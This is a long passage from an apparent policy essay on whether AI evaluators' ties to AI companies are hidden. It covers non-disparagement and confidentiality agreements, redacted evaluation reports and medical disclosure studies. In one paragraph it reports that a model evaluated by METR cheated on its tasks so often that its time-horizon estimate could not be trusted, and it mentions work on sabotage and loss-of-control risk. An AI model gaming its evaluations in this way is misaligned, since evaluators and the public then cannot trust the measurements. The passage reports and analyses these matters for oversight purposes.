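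McCandlish described some of the earlier agreements as "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden it, and that Anthropic had since released him. McCandlish then clarified that he had not meant to deny that Anthropic had ever offered secret agreements, and said it would continue to honour mutual ones. Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's, because severance usually goes to people who are laid off or dismissed, and they stood to lose only a payment they had not yet earned. But readers of a former employee's work would have been just as unaware of the agreement.

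An exception for safety concerns covers most, but not all, of what an evaluator would want to say. She might think that a company's leaders had misled their board, or that its lobbying contradicted its public statements. The company could argue that these are not safety concerns.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now have whistleblowing policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in January 2026, bans retaliation, offers an anonymous reporting line and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. It also says current and former employees must still keep trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* notes that AI companies, including these two, had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When a campaign group asked AI companies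 to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

These policies help an employee who wants to take a concern to a manager or a regulator, but the reader of an evaluation can't learn from them whether its author signed a non-disparagement agreement years ago and still abides by it.

### Why a hidden clause matters

A non-disparagement clause reduces the information available even if everyone knows about the clause, because people who would have spoken stay quiet. If the clause is secret, readers also misinterpret their silence.

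Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious problem. If it does, an insider who is free to criticise the company would speak up 80% of the time, and one who has promised not to criticise it would speak up 10% of the time. If there is no problem, neither would speak up.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such companies, each with one insider, 300 have a serious problem. If all the insiders are free to speak, 240 of the insiders at those 300 companies speak up and 60 stay silent. The 700 insiders at companies with no problem are also silent. Only 60 of the 760 silent insiders, or about 8%, therefore work at a company with a problem, so silence from an insider who is free to speak is quite reassuring.

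If all 1,000 insiders are bound, only 30 of the 300 at companies with a problem speak up. Of the 970 who stay silent, 270, or about 28%, work at companies with a problem. The chance that an insider's company had a problem was 30% to start with, so readers learn almost nothing from a bound insider's silence.

If readers don't know whether a silent insider is bound by a non-disparagement agreement or free to speak, and think the two equally likely, they should put the chance that the company has a problem at about 19%. They will then worry too little about a company whose insider is bound and too much about one whose insider is free. Other companies' secret clauses therefore hurt an honest company with nothing to hide, because its former employees' silence no longer reassures readers much.

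Readers who have never heard of such clauses, like the public before Piper's article, make a larger mistake. They assume that every insider is free to speak and put the chance of a serious problem at 8%, when the right figure may be 28%. The mistake grows with the number of silent insiders. If three stay silent, each deciding independently, these readers will put the chance at about 0.3%. If all three are bound, it should be about 24%.

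A short declaration that the insider has signed a non-disparagement agreement would correct this without requiring her to say anything about the company. Releasing her from the agreement would be better, since a declaration would not reveal what she might have said. But the contract has to allow the declaration, and OpenAI's terms forbade it. An evaluator could have declared all her OpenAI shares and still have been unable to add that she had agreed not to disparage the company in order to keep them.

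### Canaries

To get around the secrecy, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former OpenAI employees who were not under a non-disparagement obligation say so publicly, and it kept a list of their names. The idea follows the warrant canary, a statement some internet companies publish that they have never received a secret government order for customer data. If an order arrives, the company takes the statement down, and users can infer that it received one.

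The post estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found only 5 who had publicly reported being released. The 500 figure was an upper estimate based on an incomplete list of former staff. An early version of the post counted at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations, some of them in senior roles.

Four of the people the post first named turned out to be under no obligation. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had never signed a non-disparagement agreement, and Barnes said she had been released from hers. The post removed all four from its list of concerns. Their cases show that it is risky to assume a contract explains someone's silence.

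Piper doubted that many people were still bound. About half a dozen former employees whom she had interviewed before the release all told her later that OpenAI had released them. Many others confirmed the same, and she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking. She expected that the officials and evaluators on the list were free too, if they had ever signed. Most recipients hadn't announced their release. Hilton suggested that they might not want to be linked to a controversy, or might have no wish to criticise their old employer anyway.

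A canary tells readers little about people who haven't posted a statement unless many of those free to post one do so. Suppose readers think a former employee is equally likely to be bound by a non-disparagement agreement or free of one. If half of the free people post a statement, someone who hasn't posted has a two in three chance of being bound. If only one in a hundred free people posts, that chance stays at almost exactly one in two. Five statements from 500 possible signatories is much closer to the second case, so the list was good evidence about the people who signed it but practically none about the rest.

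Other forum users suggested a stronger version, in which people post a dated statement on their own websites, renewed every year, that they have signed no contract whose existence they can't mention. The statement covers contracts with any company, and people can make it before any scandal occurs. It is still voluntary, though an evaluator could require it from everyone it employs. Anyone who could not truthfully make the statement would then have to raise the matter with the employer before starting work, or turn down the job.

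### How much did the promise constrain people?

OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements were secret, so researchers could not have studied its former staff the way they studied the FDA's advisers. The best evidence is what the people who signed have said about themselves.

Barnes wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and it had not occurred to her that OpenAI might take her equity or stop her from selling it. Signing probably did have some effect on her decisions, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

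She thought other pressures did more than non-disparagement clauses to keep researchers from criticising AI companies. One was confidentiality, which already covers anything researchers learned on the inside, so a non-disparagement clause further restricts only criticism based on public information. Another was the companies' informal power. They can lose interest in collaborating with a critic, enforce their rules more strictly against the critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. A third was that many researchers want people to see them as neutral experts, not campaigners. She still thought AI companies should not have non-disparagement clauses.

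Her account should carry some weight, because she had already sold her shares and was running an organisation that tested OpenAI's models. But it is one person's recollection, and the experiments with auditors suggest that people are poor judges of what has influenced them. If she is broadly right, the gap between bound and free insiders is narrower than in the example above. If a bound insider would speak up 60% of the time instead of 10%, that insider's silence would leave the chance of a serious problem at about 15%, not far above the 8% for a free insider.

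Hilton, who had been bound until shortly before and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, objected that the post read the contract too broadly. The post claimed that signatories could not take any action that might make the company less valuable, which would rule out a good deal of regulation. Hilton thought the promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships was meant to stop people from poaching its business contacts. The reply to him was that the clause mentioned investors and that "interference" in contracts usually means anything that disrupts a business, but a note added to the post acknowledged that it was not written by lawyers and that he might be right.

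He also argued that most of these people's jobs did not involve disparaging companies. He said senior officials and evaluators already had good reason to avoid attacking a particular company, and he would have been surprised if many had felt restricted in their official duties. He thought some might not have noticed the clause when they signed. After other commenters pushed back, he agreed that his first comment had been too strong. He called OpenAI's use of the agreements highly inappropriate and thought they did more damage when the signer was more prominent and credible.

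Hilton's reading of the wording is more convincing. A report that presents test results in neutral language is hard to describe as a statement "calculated to harm" anyone's reputation, and drafting a regulation is even further from disparagement. But an evaluator may also have to make statements that are closer to disparagement, such as saying that one company's model is much more dangerous than its competitors', or telling a journalist that the company's own account of a test was misleading. Her willingness to risk a lawsuit matters more than whether she would win, because the company has a large legal department and the contract puts no limit on damages.

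Hilton and his critics disagreed about what to conclude without direct evidence. One commenter argued that it was unfair to accuse anyone of a breach of trust unless, for example, they had said something bland about OpenAI while only the clause kept them from revealing something bad they knew. The reply was that outsiders could almost never get such evidence, because a person who obeys the clause looks the same as one who has no complaints. Both points can be right, since the lack of evidence is a reason not to accuse individuals and also a reason to require everyone in these jobs to declare such agreements, which would not single anyone out.

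### What the law limits

OpenAI's agreement may never have been enforceable. Barnes later received legal advice that it probably was not. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. But this helps an employee only if she knows the clause is void and is willing to risk a lawsuit over it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) points out that a broad clause can deter people even if no court would uphold it.

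American labour law puts some limits on non-disparagement clauses. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board severely restricted their use in severance agreements, but the decision does not cover supervisors, as IT Brew (2024) reported. This exclusion matters because evaluators and governments like to hire former team leaders. The law behind the decision also protects employees' right to act together over their pay and working conditions, and a warning about a dangerous model may concern neither. In 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on the decision.

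Securities law is stricter within its own field. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes it unlawful to impede people from reporting to the commission, and the SEC can act against a contract without showing that it silenced anyone in particular. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The rule protects reports to the SEC, but not an evaluator who publishes the same criticism.

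California has two relevant laws. Since 2022, the Silenced No More Act has barred separation agreements that prevent former staff from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. That covers harassment or fraud, but an unsafe model may not be illegal. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting grave dangers to the authorities or to managers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a safety warning qualifies only if the danger is "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the protected group.

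A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. An employer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17, so that a company would break the law by imposing a clause that discourages reports, not just by enforcing it.

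The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It would presumably protect a former OpenAI engineer who now works for an evaluator if she reported OpenAI to a regulator. It would not protect a colleague who had never worked at OpenAI, because his contract is with the evaluator. Nor would the bill protect either of them for going public. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosures if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, but acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the US.

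Congress has made little progress. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. All of these were still proposals in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that attempts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September.

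Even if Congress passed the bill as drafted, an evaluator could lawfully keep a promise not to criticise a company without telling her readers about the promise. Whistleblower law protects people who decide to speak, but it does not require anyone to disclose an agreement to stay silent.

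## Confidentiality agreements and control over publication

Elizabeth Barnes thought confidentiality did more than non-disparagement clauses to keep researchers quiet. Confidentiality agreements are usually called non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), but people use that term for at least four different promises, only some of which give readers a reason to doubt an evaluation.

### Four promises called an NDA

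- A former employee promises to keep the company's trade secrets, such as its training methods.
- An evaluator promises to protect material she sees during a test, such as an unreleased model or internal logs.
- An evaluator lets the company review her report before publication and remove parts of it, or block it.
- Someone promises to hide the relationship itself, including the fact that a contract exists.

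One document can contain all four, so an evaluator who declares only that she "signed an NDA" has told readers very little.

Evaluators could hardly get access without promising to keep trade secrets and protect test material. A company that shows an outsider how it monitors its models needs to know that the details won't reach a rival or someone who wants to evade the monitoring. But these promises can also keep relevant information from evaluators. A former employee of an AI company may know that it trained a model on questions much like the ones her new employer is about to use, and be unable to tell her colleagues, so the most she can do is stay off the project.

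METR has published some of its internal rules on confidentiality. Its staff may not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. They may say that METR measured one company's model as better than another's, but they should avoid saying that no company has anything close to a certain ability, because listeners may guess that METR has seen unreleased models. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model can reveal information.

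A right to review reports before publication can favour the company. Suppose evaluators test 100 models and find a serious problem in 20. If the companies block half of the alarming reports, readers see 80 reassuring reports and 10 alarming ones. They conclude that about 11% of the models have a serious problem, rather than 20%, even though every report they read is accurate. If the companies instead persuade the evaluators to soften those ten reports, readers see 90 reassuring reports and can't tell which 10 are wrong.

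Hiding an evaluator's contract with an AI company makes blocked reports almost impossible to notice. If 100 evaluations took place but only 90 reports were published, readers who knew about all 100 could ask what happened to the other ten. Hiding the contract also prevents readers from asking who paid for the work and what the payer received in return.

Secrecy about a relationship can be harmless if it is brief, but it does more damage if it continues after people have started to rely on the work. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and its staff avoid naming the developer even in conversations where everyone knows who it is. This protects the launch date, and METR can name the company when it publishes.

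### FrontierMath

That happened with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024 to test AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. Epoch kept most of the problems private because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The best earlier models had solved about 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Few people noticed until January, when a contributor complained on LessWrong that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about the funding.

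Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing who was paying or that OpenAI had access to much of the dataset. Epoch had obtained permission to reveal the partnership only around the time of the o3 announcement. It had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was providing money, but it had not done so consistently or named the company. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known.

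Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finishing that set in January, so it could not have been used to check the December score. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but Besiroglu described this as a verbal agreement.

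None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's earlier test had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different problem sets and versions of the model. A better check would compare a model's score on problems OpenAI could see with its score on equally hard problems whose solutions Epoch had held back. But outsiders had to know about OpenAI's access to see the need for such a check.

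The December acknowledgement that OpenAI had supported FrontierMath was true but omitted the most important fact, that OpenAI owned the problems on which it had just announced a record score. Readers might have assumed the support was a donation. The mathematicians had more at stake than readers because they could have refused to contribute, but most of their work was done by December.

Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition of the contract. He promised that Epoch would in future tell contributors at the outset about funding, data access and the intended use of their work. Epoch also went ahead with the held-back set, and in its later posts about FrontierMath scores it states which problems OpenAI can see.

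### OpenAI's review of METR's reports

METR has been more open about its contracts. In a note on independence at the start of its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR wrote that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. It added that no other report then on its website had needed such approval. METR included much the same note in its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol the following June (METR 2026).

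A footnote in the two later reports explains the terms. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not approve conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

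The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows how much that right could matter. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. If those scores had been alarming, METR might have reached the opposite conclusion, and OpenAI could have blocked its publication. Readers therefore have to trust that OpenAI would have kept to the informal understanding even when doing so was against its interests.

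### Anthropic's redactions

METR's work with Anthropic began with reviewing reports that the company had written about its own models. In October 2025 METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of a report on the risk that a model would sabotage Anthropic's work and found the redactions justified on balance.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, of which Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR (2026) thought that one of the four should have been labeled commercially sensitive information instead, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. But it concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. Readers could not have reached that conclusion from the public version.

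A company can also leave evidence out without marking a redaction. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it drew heavily on unpublished tests and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold them, but in May METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. Whatever control Anthropic had over its confidential information did not prevent METR from publishing this criticism.

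In its own assessment of risks at four companies, made in February and March 2026, METR gave the companies more control over publication. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR would publish, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

By the autumn METR had clearer terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important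 evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, but other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only the benchmark scores could therefore believe that the pace had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled. METR also drew on evidence that readers could not see, and acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

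Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who had explained its non-disparagement clauses, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In October, Anthropic had given two general reasons for withholding safety information: some could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its right to redact was broader than these stated reasons and covered anything non-public.

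Anthropic could apply both reasons in good faith and still remove the most useful evidence. The best evidence of whether AI is speeding up a company's research is a record of what the company did and how well it worked, which is also what a competitor would most want. A promise to redact only real secrets is therefore less reassuring here than in a report on a topic such as how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

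Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported for a French technology site that Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusions. METR used that freedom in a second document published the same day. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR needed access to the private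 version to tell the public how much less certain it was.

### OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors

No standards exist yet for how embedded evaluators should report their findings, as Anthropic noted in September. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November, and the publicly known terms vary.

Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they commit Apollo to publishing two reports and to including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is an improvement on METR's June terms, under which only an informal understanding protected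 unfavourable conclusions.

Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a fair precaution, since an engineer may misremember something or speak carelessly. But an employee may be the only source for a fact, and OpenAI could then keep it out of the report by refusing to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

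Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some of them. METR will choose its own priorities when it studies OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within the access that the two have agreed on.

OpenAI's employees may also worry about what they can safely tell an evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking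 to METR was his job. Outsiders have not seen the messages and can't tell which account is right. But if employees are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will say less, and what they leave out won't be marked as a redaction.

### What an evaluator can declare about a confidential contract

An evaluator can describe a confidential contract without revealing the secrets it protects. A useful declaration would cover five things:

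- That the contract exists. METR's public list of its evaluations, in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, marks 12 of the 15 entries as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. All three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.
- Who the parties are, including anyone who paid for the work or owns the results. Epoch's contributors lacked this information.
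- When the access and the review took place. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November and published on 19 November, so readers can see that OpenAI had the draft for five days.
- What the company could do to the report. A right to correct errors, a right to remove secrets and a right to block the whole report are very different, and readers need to know which ones the company had even if it never used them.
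- Whether the company removed anything, and whether a conclusion depends on it.

For example, an evaluator could write that she tested a model in March under a contract with its developer that let the company remove confidential information but not change her conclusions. She could add that the company removed two passages, one of which was her main evidence for the third finding. Readers would then know to rely on that finding only as far as they trust her, and the developer's competitors would learn almost nothing useful.

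A former employee can make a shorter declaration. Unless the agreement itself is secret, as OpenAI's exit agreement was, she can name her old company, say that she still owes it a duty of confidentiality, and say whether she has agreed to let it review what she publishes.

An evaluator can disclose only what the contract allows, so she has to negotiate disclosure before signing, when she can still walk away. Epoch tried to be open after it had accepted a contract that forbade disclosure, and it needed OpenAI's permission to tell the mathematicians that they were writing problems for OpenAI. Evaluators with few other sources of access or money will find it harder to insist on disclosure. This is a reason to require it of every evaluator, so that a company can't turn to another evaluator willing to keep the contract secret.

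A declaration does not replace the missing evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Research on how people could lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods, so other researchers need to see the evidence to dispute what it means. In an established field, a reader can take an auditor's signature as a sign that the auditor applied known tests. METR had no such tests to apply in its November assessment, and its staff disagreed about the result. If the evidence has to stay secret, the company could show it to a second evaluator, who would tell the public whether the redactions were justified and whether the conclusions followed. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports in this way, and another evaluator could review METR's.

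## Whether people declare their ties in full

Premise 2 of the case for disclosure is that people who have to declare their ties will declare them fully. But an evaluator may leave a contract off the form even when its terms allow her to disclose it. Medicine is the best place to test the premise, because American drug companies have to report what they pay doctors, and researchers can compare those reports with what the doctors declare.

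### Charles Nemeroff

Before 2013 no such public record existed, and universities relied largely on what their doctors told them. Charles Nemeroff chaired the psychiatry department at Emory University and led studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Federal rules required researchers with NIH grants to tell their university about any "significant financial interest" that might appear to affect a study. The NIH interpreted this as at least $10,000 from one company, or 5% ownership of it. The university then had to review the interest and deal with any conflict.

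In 2004 Emory's conflict of interest committee found that Nemeroff had declared no financial interest in Merck, which sponsored one of his trials, although Merck had paid him $40,000 in 2002 and $48,000 in 2003. The committee wrote to him about his "many violations" and referred the matter to the dean. But it missed most of his income from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer, apparently because he had not reported it.

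The rest came out because Chuck Grassley, the senator who later introduced the AI whistleblower bill, asked the companies for their figures. His letter to Emory's president compared them with the figures Emory had supplied (Grassley 2008). Nemeroff had declared $15,000 from GSK for 2002, while the company reported $232,248. For 2004, he had declared $9,999, while the company reported $171,031. He had signed university documents promising to accept no more than $10,000 a year from any one company, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Emory psychiatrist accused of not reporting drug company income*. He also led an NIH study of GSK's antidepressant Paxil from 2000 to 2002, while GSK was paying him to give talks.

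Emory University's *Emory Announces Actions Following Investigation* (2008) stated that Nemeroff had not reported more than $800,000 in income from GSK for over 250 talks in six years. Nemeroff said he had believed educational lectures were exempt. Emory replied that its policies did not exempt them and that he should have asked if he was unsure. He gave up the chairmanship after 17 years but remained a professor, and Emory barred him from its grant applications for at least two years.

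Emory found no evidence that the talks had biased his research. It also accepted, based on his slides and interviews with attendees, that he had spoken about depression in general and not about particular drugs. But GSK had told Grassley that the researcher gave more than 50 talks on Paxil in 2000 alone, so even after two investigations outsiders could not be sure what the company had paid for.

### What Open Payments records

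Grassley had already proposed a law to make companies publish such payments, and Emory supported the idea when it announced its findings. Congress later passed a version of it, which led to Open Payments, a public database covering payments since August 2013. *Industry payments to physician journal editors* explains that drug and device manufacturers must report what they pay to doctors and teaching hospitals or risk large fines. The duty to report falls on the payer, who has less reason than the doctor to leave a payment out.

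The database lists research funding, ownership interests and general payments, such as consulting fees, travel and meals, separately. To check a declaration, researchers match the doctor's name, specialty and location to an entry in the database. They then add up the payments from a fixed period, often the previous three years, and see which of the paying companies the doctor named.

A company with no approved product does not have to report to the database, so a start-up can pay a doctor without the payment appearing there. Companies also make mistakes. *Assessing concordance of financial conflicts of interest disclosures with payments' databases* (El-Rayess, Khamis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 27 studies, seven of which also checked whether the ties that authors had declared appeared in the companies' records. In those seven, between 23% and 85% of the declared ties were missing. Some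 of those companies may have had no duty to report, but either way a mismatch does not prove that the doctor is at fault.

### How much goes undeclared

Most studies find that a high share of doctors have undeclared payments, but the share varies widely. Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians*, combined 23 studies covering 5,984 authors and found that 66% had at least one undeclared payment. The figures in individual studies ranged from 8% to 99%. Measured by value, 33% of the money was undeclared (95% confidence interval 12% to 58%). Taheri and colleagues advise treating these averages with caution because the studies counted different things.

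Clinical guidelines are a good comparison for AI evaluations because a small group of experts writes advice that many others follow. *Financial conflicts of interest among US physician authors of 2020 clinical practice guidelines* (Mooghali, Glick and colleagues, 2023) covers 270 authors of 20 guidelines. Every society that issued one of these guidelines had a conflict of interest policy. Only 101 authors (37%) declared a tie to industry, but 199 (74%) had one when the researchers included payments recorded in a database. Only four of the authors with ties had declared them completely accurately. Of the 22 panel chairs, 18 had ties, and none of the 18 had declared them accurately.

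The study counted payments of any size from drug or device companies, whether or not they related to the guideline. It covered three years, while some societies asked only about the past one or two. When the researchers applied each society's own period, the number of authors with incomplete disclosures fell from 184 to 160, so the longer period explains little of the underreporting.

A narrower definition of relevance makes a much bigger difference. Three of the studies that El-Rayess and colleagues reviewed, one in sports medicine and two in plastic surgery, reported undeclared shares of 83%, 64% and 63% when they counted all payments, but 25%, 20% and 6% when they counted only payments related to the article's subject.

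Some groups of authors mostly declare their relevant payments in full. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, which covered research on inflammatory bowel disease, found relevant payments to 116 of 283 authors. Of those 116, 77% had declared all of the payments, 10% some and 13% none.

The two studies differ widely on how far a reader can trust a blank declaration. In the guidelines study, 101 of the 169 authors who declared nothing had received industry payments. That is 60%, compared with 74% of authors overall. In the bowel disease study, 167 authors had no relevant payments and 15 had some but declared none, so a blank declaration left only about an 8% chance of a relevant payment. The studies differ in field, authors and definitions, but a reader who doesn't know what authors were asked to declare can't tell which result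 a blank declaration is closer to.

### José Baselga

Open Payments made it possible to check declarations, but someone still had to check them. José Baselga was chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and a former president of the American Association for Cancer Research. Most major medical journals asked authors to list recent financial relationships that could pose a conflict. On its forms, the association threatened authors with a three-year publishing ban for leaving one out, but it had never banned anybody.

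Baselga had ties that his readers did not know about. The cancer center that employed him said that he had told it about his outside work, and that telling the journals was his responsibility. The journals mostly relied on trust. Rita Redberg, the editor of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, said her journal did not have the resources for routine checks.

Reporters from ProPublica and *The New York Times* made the comparison in 2018. Open Payments listed nearly $3.5 million in payments to Baselga from nine companies between August 2013 and the end of 2017. He had declared no industry ties in more than 100 articles, about 60% of those he had published since 2013. That share rose to 87% in 2017. In 2014 and 2015 he received more than $3 million from the drug company Roche for his stake in a business it had bought. In 2015 he published an article on a trial of a Roche drug and wrote that he had "nothing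 to disclose". Fourteen of his co-authors declared ties to Roche.

Baselga said that the omissions were unintentional and that much of his industry work was public knowledge. He promised to correct 17 articles but argued that 62 others needed no declaration because they described laboratory or conceptual work. The reporters answered that early research helps companies decide which products to pursue. In about two-thirds of the articles that omitted his ties, at least one co-author had declared industry ties, so those colleagues evidently thought that such ties should be declared for the same research.

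Baselga resigned less than a week after the story appeared. Before he did, the hospital responded to the story by arguing that disclosure rules were vague and inconsistent, according to The Cancer Letter's *José Baselga resigns as physician-in-chief at Memorial Sloan Kettering* (2018). The hospital also gave him $1.5 million in severance, which Thomas and Ornstein found in its tax documents (*Memorial Sloan Kettering Gave Top Doctor $1.5M*, 2020).

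Nemeroff's employer could not have found his missing income without the companies' help, but any editor could have found Baselga's by searching his name in a free public database, where it was listed for years. The threat of a ban evidently did little to encourage full disclosure when nobody checked the declarations.

### Why declarations are incomplete

Few studies have asked people why they did not declare their ties in full. Taheri and colleagues describe a survey of 91 doctors who had not fully declared their payments at an orthopaedic surgery meeting, of whom 36 replied. The most common explanation, given by 14, was that the payment was unrelated to their presentation. Five said they had misunderstood the requirements, four said they had declared the payment but the organisers had left it out of the programme, three blamed a co-author who had handled the form, and two said they had omitted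 it by accident. A survey like this is unlikely to detect concealment.

People often disagree in good faith about which ties are relevant, but authors are poor judges of relevance. Across nine studies, a median of 45% of undeclared payments were directly or indirectly connected to the work. A form could avoid this problem if authors had to list every tie to any company in the industry and someone else decided which ones matter.

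Vague rules can lead people to leave out ties, but they can also serve as an excuse for doing so. If an exemption is badly drafted, it could be unclear whether someone must declare a drug company's payment for a lecture about depression. But Nemeroff had received a formal warning in 2004, and after that he had every reason to ask what the rules required.

Authors probably fail to declare many meals because they forget them, but meals and drinks made up less than 1% of the undeclared money in the guidelines study. Research funding that companies had paid through an institution made up 83%, and an author may not think of that as personal income. That left about $3.6 million in consulting fees, royalties, travel and similar payments, paid directly to the authors.

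People usually declare large, relevant ties more fully than small or unrelated ones. In the sports medicine study, 85% of authors who had received less than $10,000 had discrepancies, compared with 16% of those who had received more than $500,000. Other studies found that authors declared related payments more often than unrelated ones. This suggests that most incomplete declarations are careless, not dishonest, since people who wanted to deceive readers would presumably hide their largest and most relevant ties. It is less reassuring about the few large omissions, which matter most and which a clearer form would not prevent. El-Rayess and colleagues looked for evidence on how often the motive was deception and found none.

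### Payments after the vote

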